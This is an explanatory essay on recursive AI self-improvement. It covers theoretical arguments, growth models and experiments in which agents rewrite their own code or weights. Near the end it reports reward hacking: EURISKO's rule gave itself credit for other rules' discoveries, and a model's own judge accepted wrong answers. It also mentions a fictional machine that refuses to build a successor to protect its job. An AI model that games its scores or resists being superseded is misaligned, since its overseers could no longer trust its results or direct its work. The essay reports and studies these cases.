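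There is some evidence that narrow systems can at least help improve computing. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that found more efficient sorting methods, which programmers now use in real software. AlphaDev doesn't have general intelligence by any ordinary definition. But faster sorting did little to help it find its next discovery, so this example doesn't show that a narrow machine can improve itself repeatedly.

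The best contrary case is that AI research needs judgement that comes only with general intelligence. A researcher may have hundreds of ideas but only enough computing power for three large experiments. She has to guess which ideas are worth testing and whether a method that works on a small model will work on a big one. If a score suddenly jumps, she has to decide whether she has made a discovery or a mistake. She also has to judge whether a higher score would make the model more useful. She relies on years of failed experiments, knowledge of other fields and a sense of what people want to make these decisions. A machine that could only program might write a huge amount of code without getting any closer to a better successor.

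Scientific American, writing after November 2025, also noted that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. Some newer evidence also supports the contrary case. In Anthropic's biology exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how new its ideas were, and a researcher with that weakness could waste a lot of computing power.

But even if this case is right, it doesn't show that a machine must surpass people in general before it can improve itself recursively. The researcher in the example has ordinary human general intelligence. If research requires judgement like hers, a machine has to match that of a good researcher, which it could do while remaining worse than people at driving, friendship or comedy.

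People could also supply the judgement by choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while machines did the rest. Each better model could still help to build the next. This would be recursive self-improvement by the broader definitions, though not by Anthropic's, and its speed would be limited by how quickly people made decisions.

### Superhuman, but stuck

A machine could also surpass people overall and still fail to improve itself. This would be impossible if an increase in intelligence always brought a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and identifies it as the most crucial one in the argument. It would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if gains shrank from one generation to the next, or if more intelligent systems weren't better designers.

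Suppose a machine does research twice as fast as the whole team that built it, but the next improvement requires ten times as much research as the last. The machine will need five times as long as the team did, so progress slows down even though the machine exceeds its makers.

How developers built the machine also matters. Copying a human brain into a computer might produce human-level intelligence, but copying it more accurately would only produce a better copy. Chalmers contrasts this with machine learning, where developers can improve the learning method or extend the training. Current AI systems are built with machine learning, so they don't face this particular obstacle. But even if developers can extend a method, each extension won't necessarily make the next one easier.

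A capable machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he replies that it could gradually improve itself instead. Chalmers sets aside refusal, disasters and deliberate prevention as "defeaters", and claims only that superintelligence would follow if none occurred. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong.

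*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a mathematical model in which AI could meet the condition for accelerating self-improvement at any level of capability. A system below the human level might therefore meet it, while one above that level might not. The acceleration is also small at first and can look like ordinary progress, so the absence of a dramatic acceleration is only weak evidence that the process hasn't begun. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly warns that developers could cross the threshold without realising.

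### Who has to prove what?

People who claim that a machine exceeds general human cognition must support that claim. If they can't, others can reasonably decline to believe it. But declining to believe a claim is different from believing the opposite. Someone who says that AI can't improve itself because no machine is superhuman is also claiming that self-improvement requires general superiority to humans, and must support that claim too.

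Advocates of an intelligence explosion have to support several claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step in a possible route to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole route, and the same is true of the route to an intelligence explosion. The Riemann proof is good evidence that AI can do exceptional mathematics, but advocates need other evidence that AI can train a better model, and still more that the better model makes the next improvement easier.

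How much evidence people need also depends on what they are deciding. A homeowner may sensibly buy insurance against a fire that has less than a 1% chance of happening, but nobody should accuse a neighbour of arson on those odds. A government can similarly monitor automated AI research without conclusive proof that a superhuman machine exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that AI can be hard to control without surpassing people in every cognitive domain, for instance when people use a more limited system widely or let it influence important decisions.

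No one has demonstrated a superintelligent system, which is strong evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has already happened. By definition, an explosion would have produced a system far above the human level. Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. People who could use such a system would be unlikely to overlook its ability, even without an agreed definition of general intelligence. If someone began with a 5% probability that a released system was this capable, and a 99% chance that people would demonstrate it if it were, finding no demonstration should lower that probability to about 0.05%. Elon Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived therefore needs much more support than a mathematical proof, however impressive. A secret system would be harder to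 rule out, as would self-improvement that had only just begun.

Forecasts that treat superhuman systems as established have a similar problem. Past forecasters were often too confident about when such systems would arrive. Chalmers notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, though Yudkowsky later marked that article "obsolete". These failures count against the dates more than against the idea that AI could improve itself. A forecast that starts from an existing superhuman machine has to account for the chance that no such machine exists. If a forecaster puts the probability that one exists at 20%, and the probability that it would cause an intelligence explosion within five years at 50%, the chance of an explosion by that route is 10%.

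## When would improvements in AI compound, and when would they fade?

Suppose AI systems as capable as people take over processor design and need two years of thinking to double a processor's speed. They then move to the new processors and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

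The argument assumes that each doubling takes as much thinking as the last. The result changes if later doublings are harder:

| Thinking needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | Infinitely many within 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years | Infinitely many within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2 and 2 years | Steady exponential growth |
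| Three times as much | 2, 3 and 4.5 years | Slower and slower growth |

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs a similar assumption, Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that smarter machines are proportionately better at designing machines. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

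Hardly anyone expects speed or intelligence to become infinite, because the laws of physics limit both. Chalmers argues that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so machines could far surpass people before reaching them. People disagree mainly about how far and how fast improvement would go before something other than physics stopped it.

### Do good ideas run out?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has justified the growth rates that an intelligence explosion requires. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times that of an average person.

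At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates of the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster, hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of the world's population, which had been growing at an accelerating rate. If the trend had continued, the population would have become infinite in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

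He expects the same of AI because research usually gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell eighteenfold, so companies had to put in far more labour and money to maintain that pace.

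These figures show that a fixed research effort would achieve less and less. Progress can still avoid slowing down if effort grows, as it did in the chip industry. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would supply the extra effort. Whether that would be enough to keep progress from slowing depends on how quickly effort grows compared with the difficulty of the research.

Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he's right that decades of rapid growth in one quantity wouldn't justify forecasting hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude. But his argument is much weaker against a forecast of a tenfold acceleration lasting three years, which would be much less extraordinary and would still produce 30 years of progress at the earlier pace.

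François Chollet made a related objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it grows up in, so improving the brain alone has a limited effect. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists build better tools and use them to do more science. Yet he thought science advances at a roughly steady pace, because the growing effort only just makes up for the growing difficulty.

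But whether progress looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. A fixed gain in points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given player by a fixed factor, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Scientific progress has no agreed scale, so Chollet's claim is hard to test. His point about culture is also weaker if AI systems can read what people have written, use their tools and share results with thousands of copies.

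### The bootstrap fallacy

Some older sceptics thought that no machine could keep improving itself without limit, and called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces their view to decades of failure. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and researchers built a long series of programs meant to learn as people do. AM and Eurisko, two programs that searched for new concepts, came closest, but both stalled after promising starts.

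The sceptics also argued that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that people stop developing new basic abilities when they grow up. They added that any efficient learner has to favour some explanations over others, which helps when those explanations tend to be right but can leave it stuck when they aren't.

Hall replies that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled too. It searches by trial and error, like the early AI programs, but it didn't stop at single-celled life. He thinks science is the best counterexample. A scientist can hold mistaken assumptions for a whole career, but the scientific community eventually replaces those assumptions, and there is no obvious limit to what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

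This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must stop, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would accelerate. Hall notes that science and technology have grown exponentially by building on their own results. But the number of scientists and the amount of money also grew, so this history doesn't show how a community of fixed size would progress.

Hall expected a slow takeoff. He thought the first human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, and that unlimited feedback would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. AI became good at programming early, which removes his first reason for expecting a slow takeoff, but the second may still hold.

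### A race between effort and difficulty

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computation. Let R be the research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% if research effort stays the same.

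Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI does all the research.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the growth rate varies as A^0.1, so it rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, each time A doubles. Each doubling therefore takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months. If λ is 0.4 instead, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.1), and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

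| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Long run | Infinitely many doublings in about 15 years | Slower and slower growth without end |

The two cases have very different long-run results, but they look much alike at first. After two doublings, telling them apart would mean distinguishing 11.2 months from 12.9, and nobody can measure the efficiency of AI software that precisely. Even after ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient, the slow case has taken less than twice as long as the fast one.

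Real-world limits would stop growth in the fast case well before it became infinite. Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations today. After 87 doublings of efficiency, it would take less than one operation, which is impossible. The last doublings would also have to happen in days, then seconds, although researchers need time to run experiments and train new models. The fast case is therefore a prediction of rapid growth for some period, but the formula doesn't determine how long that period would be.

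Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes what he calls a labour explosion, in which a company can run more and more AI researchers of the same quality, and isn't really a model of intelligence. AI could also use its research to make smarter researchers, so the model may underestimate what is possible.

### What if people still do part of the work?

A ten-week research project might consist of five weeks of writing code and five weeks of meetings, decisions and physical installation. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so automating the coding can at most double the project's speed. In general, automating a share p of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%.

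Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter much more than automating the first few. Going from 0% to 50% automation doubles a company's maximum speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. AI's effect on research could seem modest for years and then increase suddenly as a result.

The rule assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, so the limit is less strict if researchers can change how they work. For example, they might replace one slow expert review with hundreds of automated checks, and so need less of the work that AI can't do.

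The same problem can arise within the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. As that process becomes very cheap, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the other, so further improvements hardly matter. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient.

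Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the easy improvements. They think AI will probably help most where it can easily check its results, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in finding a fundamentally better design. A series of spurts could still add up to a lot of progress, but the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining, which they define as continuing without more human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

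### Can cleverness replace chips?

AI companies spend most of their research computing on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024. If a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a week, a thousand automated researchers can propose a thousand ideas but test only ten a week. Research wouldn't go much faster unless they were better at choosing which ten to test.

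They might be. A better researcher can also test an idea on a smaller model, abandon a hopeless experiment early, or learn more from the results. The dispute is about how far this can go. Suppose a company begins with one unit of research labour and one unit of computing, and AI increases its labour a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same:

| How labour and computing combine | Research effort (initially 1) |
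|---|---|
| Only the scarcer one counts | 1 |
| Multiply their square roots | 10 |
| Either can fully replace the other (take their average) | 50.5 |

The middle rule is enough to reverse the growth model's result. The AI researchers are just as good as before, but they have to wait for experiments, so research effort now grows only with the square root of A. The growth rate therefore varies as A^(0.5λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time.

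One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training a small model takes half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and research effort could again keep pace with A. This works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers can learn what works in the newest models only by testing something nearly as large, experiments will need more computation as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues say nobody knows which is true.

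The direct evidence is weak. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier used changes in the relative price of labour and computing to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips, though this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

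Computing power may also limit what better algorithms can do in a finished model. In 2025 work discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements therefore help mainly when developers also use more computation.

In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, multiplied by training computation. With efficiency 5 and computation 10, capability is 50. Raising efficiency to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more unless computation also increases. An automated research team could therefore discover better algorithms that nobody had enough computing power to use.

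However, researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work better at small scale. So the historical pattern doesn't rule out such algorithms.

Better AI can also earn money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate feedback loop, in which capabilities raise revenue, revenue buys chips and data, and these raise capabilities. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone couldn't. But building data centres takes longer than rewriting code and may face political obstacles. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

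### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues expressed their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a number that AI companies could in principle measure. In the loop they consider, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and that effort makes software more efficient again. The acceleration sustains itself if the resulting efficiency gain is larger than the initial one.

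They estimate three links:

1. **From effort to efficiency.** Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled. They infer that, in the long run, a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. In Jones's model, this means that λ and β are about equal.
2. **From efficiency to capability.** They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
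3. **From capability to effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 7 points gained by tripling efficiency would have to triple research effort, which means each point would have to raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

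They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. This is well below 15%, so they concluded that feedback was not yet self-sustaining. At 9% per point, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort.

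The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point, which would make their conclusion safer.

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. They used an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold when all parts of the process are counted. If this is right and research effort only tripled, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% would be enough. But effort may have grown faster than they assumed, because companies have begun to use far more AI labour in research, and this would raise the requirement again. The conclusion deserves little confidence because changing one number to another plausible value can change it.

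The 9% is also an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Suppose the first 12 points doubled engineers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published their estimate in September 2026, before the newest models came out.

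Even if the loop became strong enough for improvements to compound, it might speed up only the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve software, such as coding, mathematics and designing experiments. Broad capabilities, which matter for most of the economy, could improve at the usual pace. But an accelerating system might discover a much better way to learn, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

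### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A better model can't help build its successor until developers have designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Most mathematical models of self-improvement leave it out by treating progress as continuous, and he shows that this makes infinite growth look much easier to reach than it is.

Suppose an AI system starts with a capability of 2, and each successor takes six months to build and has the square of its predecessor's capability. Over two years, capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date because only two successors can be built each year.

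If a system gains only one point of capability per generation, but its generation time halves from six months to three, then to one and a half, and so on, it completes infinitely many generations in a year. Its capability therefore passes every finite level. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. Even generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

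He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own harness, but the harness is a small part of the system, and improvements to it would soon run out. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. AI could shorten many of these times but not eliminate them.

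Ord therefore thinks a different sequence is plausible. Progress is first exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations of AI shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time stops shrinking, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off near some limit. Training data or model design could set that limit, so it might be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

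If this is right, rising growth rates don't show that AI capability will become infinite. A capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than exponentially, but it could continue like this forever without ever reaching infinity. No one can predict the eventual result from a short period of measurement either, because the strength of the feedback may change. This would limit the value of Cunningham and colleagues' estimate even if every number in it were exact.

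The choice of measure can also make a small improvement look like an explosion. Suppose we measure a system by how long it works on average before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen from, say, 99.9% to 100%. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer task, but the system could still be worse than people at learning or inventing things.

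Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Compounding for a while

A temporary period of compounding can still make a large difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes it with a reproduction number, similar to the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If a gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, the number is above 1 and gains compound. If it leads to a smaller one, the number is below 1 and they fade. The formula is:

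reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, *a* is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A company that finds many improvements but takes too long to check them, or can't combine them in one model, has a low χ.

In one scenario, *a* stays at 3 while capability rises from 0 today towards 1, the limit of current methods. The model assumes AGI arrives when capability reaches 0.5.

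| Capability | Share that survives (χ) | Growing difficulty (σ) | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

The number first rises because companies get better at using AI's contributions, then falls because progress becomes harder. Gains therefore compound for a while but fade again before AGI. AGI still arrives after 12.9 years, instead of the 24 it would take without any feedback. The number could rise above 1 again if researchers discovered a new method that raised the limit.

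Other scenarios change only the strength of the feedback. When a is 0.5, gains never compound, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. When a is 15, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows less than six months later. These dates aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, the capability level for superintelligence is assumed, and the 24-year baseline comes from surveys of experts. The comparison between scenarios is more useful, because it shows that feedback too weak to compound can still bring superintelligence decades sooner.

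More money and staff speed up progress in this model, but they don't change the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that gains are compounding. More resources also can't make the compounding arbitrarily fast. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to improve research, gains can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year.

Measuring one company at a time could also miss compounding. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would fade if it worked alone. Suppose also that each unit of progress at one company produces 0.4 units at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both companies make one unit of progress, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, so their gains compound.

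## Has any AI system been shown to improve itself repeatedly?

To test whether self-improvement compounds, researchers have let AI systems change their own code or weights and measured the results. By November 2026, several systems had become better at their tasks this way, but there was little evidence that any had become better at improving itself.

Suppose an agent rewrites its own code and its score on some programming tasks rises from 60% to 70%. This is recursive self-improvement only if four things are true:

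1. The agent keeps the change. A model that corrects one answer after a second look will make the same mistake tomorrow.
2. The change helps on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
3. The new version still does better when both versions get the same computing power. An agent that simply tries every task five times will usually score higher.
4. The new version is better at finding the next change.

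The first three can all be true of a system that never gets any better at improving itself, so only the last shows recursion.

New tasks matter because scores are noisy. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated what would happen if a system tried 99 useless changes and kept each one that beat the best score so far. If the noise in each score is independent, the system would keep about four of them on average, and its score would seem to rise steadily.

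Growing gains don't prove recursion either. If an early version of a system raises the score by 0.1 and a later version raises it by 0.8, the later one may be better at making improvements, or it may have started from a system that was easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives both versions the same starting system and budget, then compares what they produce. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly requires the new version to achieve a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that researchers should freeze both versions before the final comparison.

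### Early attempts

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could also invent, change and rate those rules. It won a national space-battle game tournament that year and again in 1982, after the game's rules had changed, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). But one of EURISKO's rules got a nearly perfect rating without discovering anything important, by adding its own name to the credits whenever another rule made a discovery.

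Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that avoids this problem. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than leaving the code alone. Such proofs are almost never possible for real AI systems. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

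Self-play worked much better in practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself and learning from the games, so its opponent improved as it did. But people had set the rules, the training method and the reward for winning, and AlphaZero couldn't change any of them.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They began with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The model's weights never changed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, and that agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new agent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, or on Polyglot, a set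 of tasks in several programming languages. It kept every agent that could still edit code, even those with low scores, because weak agents sometimes had strong descendants.

| Test of the best agent | Original agent | Rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after a search on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
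| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model in the same harness | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence that the changes help on new tasks, although the gain in the fourth is small. It's harder to tell how much of the improvement would remain if computing power were held equal. One of the changes was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt, which uses more computing power.

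Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. This version improved at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests the later agents were better at making changes. But the two runs built up different archives, so the later agents may also have had better code to start from. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat this kind of comparison as evidence that letting the improver change is useful over a whole run, but not as a substitute for a swap test.

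The experiment also assumes that agents that code better are also better at rewriting themselves, which is plausible because rewriting themselves is a coding task. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the best current agent may not produce the best descendants. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore uses the success of an agent's descendants to guide the search.

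The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and its best agent still performed worse than the best commercial agents of the time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not settle whether a longer run would have matched them. The agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or managed the archive.

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applied the same idea to agents that do AI research tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent spends a fixed budget improving a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the rewrite if it scores higher on data that the research agent could not see.

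Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Keeping seven rewrites is not impressive in itself, since about four of 99 useless ones would pass by chance, and two further runs kept only two and four.

Four benchmarks that had no influence on the run provide much stronger evidence. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. All the agents worked under the same limits on each benchmark, so the gains didn't come simply from using more resources. But the version from step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four, so the last two rewrites didn't help everywhere.

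Many of the changes reduced waste. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, and at many steps it received the full history of its work. The final agent tried several strategies and replaced the history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Other changes were useless, such as a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, which never altered a choice.

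The engineers' agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the eight-day run shows a fixed improver repeatedly improving another agent. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the new agents were better improvers in what they call an ignition test. They had both the engineers' agent and the step-47 version try to improve the same starting system, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were almost equal, at 0.782 for the engineers' agent and 0.780 for the step-47 version. The step-47 version got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the results varied too much between runs to establish that it was faster.

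The researchers called the result inconclusive and said that running enough extra trials to settle it would cost too much. The test was also demanding because the new agent had to beat the product of two years of engineering, so even a tie would be notable. A swap test against the original, simpler agent would show whether the rewrites had made the system better at making improvements than it was before.

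### Faster code for the computers underneath

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, improves other programs rather than its own harness. It uses language models to propose changes to a population of programs, scores the results against a measurable goal, and builds on the better ones. Srikanth and colleagues discuss it alongside other systems that write kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on AI chips.

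Faster kernels reduce the computing time needed to train and run the language models that AlphaEvolve depends on. This gain, like any from faster training code, is recursive only if the time saved is used to build a model that is better at finding further speed-ups. People still design most of the search procedure in such systems, so the systems don't improve the way they search.

### Models that change their own weights

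In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model from the Qwen3.5 family, with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights without any training. They gave the model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could write code to change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its changes.

The model often failed to finish its answers. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of one type, and the model then finished its answers more often. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, without extra computation per answer.

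Fan and colleagues ran eight of these sessions and report that accuracy "only rises" over them. But the model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and each session began with the original weights. The three edits it submitted therefore didn't build on one another, and the accuracies of three unrelated edits would be in rising order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can improve its own weights, but not that it can do so repeatedly. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model edit itself again, which would be a much better test of repeated improvement.

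The smaller models did far worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits, while the 4- and 9-billion-weight models made edits that broke them. The 9-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. This suggests that the ability depends on model size, although the comparison is based on very few sessions.

Even the largest model's judgement was uneven. When Fan and colleagues damaged a small part of a copy of it, the model found the fault and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Its repair to the damaged part would have restored accuracy to 55% on its own, but the model also changed 19 undamaged parts, which undid much of the gain.

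In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) repeatedly improved a food-delivery company's customer-service model by training each version on corrections to the previous version's mistakes. After five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, below the 4.60% of GPT-5.4, the model being replaced. Accuracy in simulated conversations rose much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%. An outside model found the mistakes and wrote the corrections, and a person approved each release, so the customer-service model was not doing the work of improving itself.

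### Why self-improvement goes wrong

EURISKO's self-crediting rule was an early case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what its designers wanted. Language models can do the same when they judge their own work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers, so a different judge might not have solved the problem.

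Models also struggle to find their own mistakes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite research showing that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. In another experiment, repeated self-criticism stopped helping after a few rounds.

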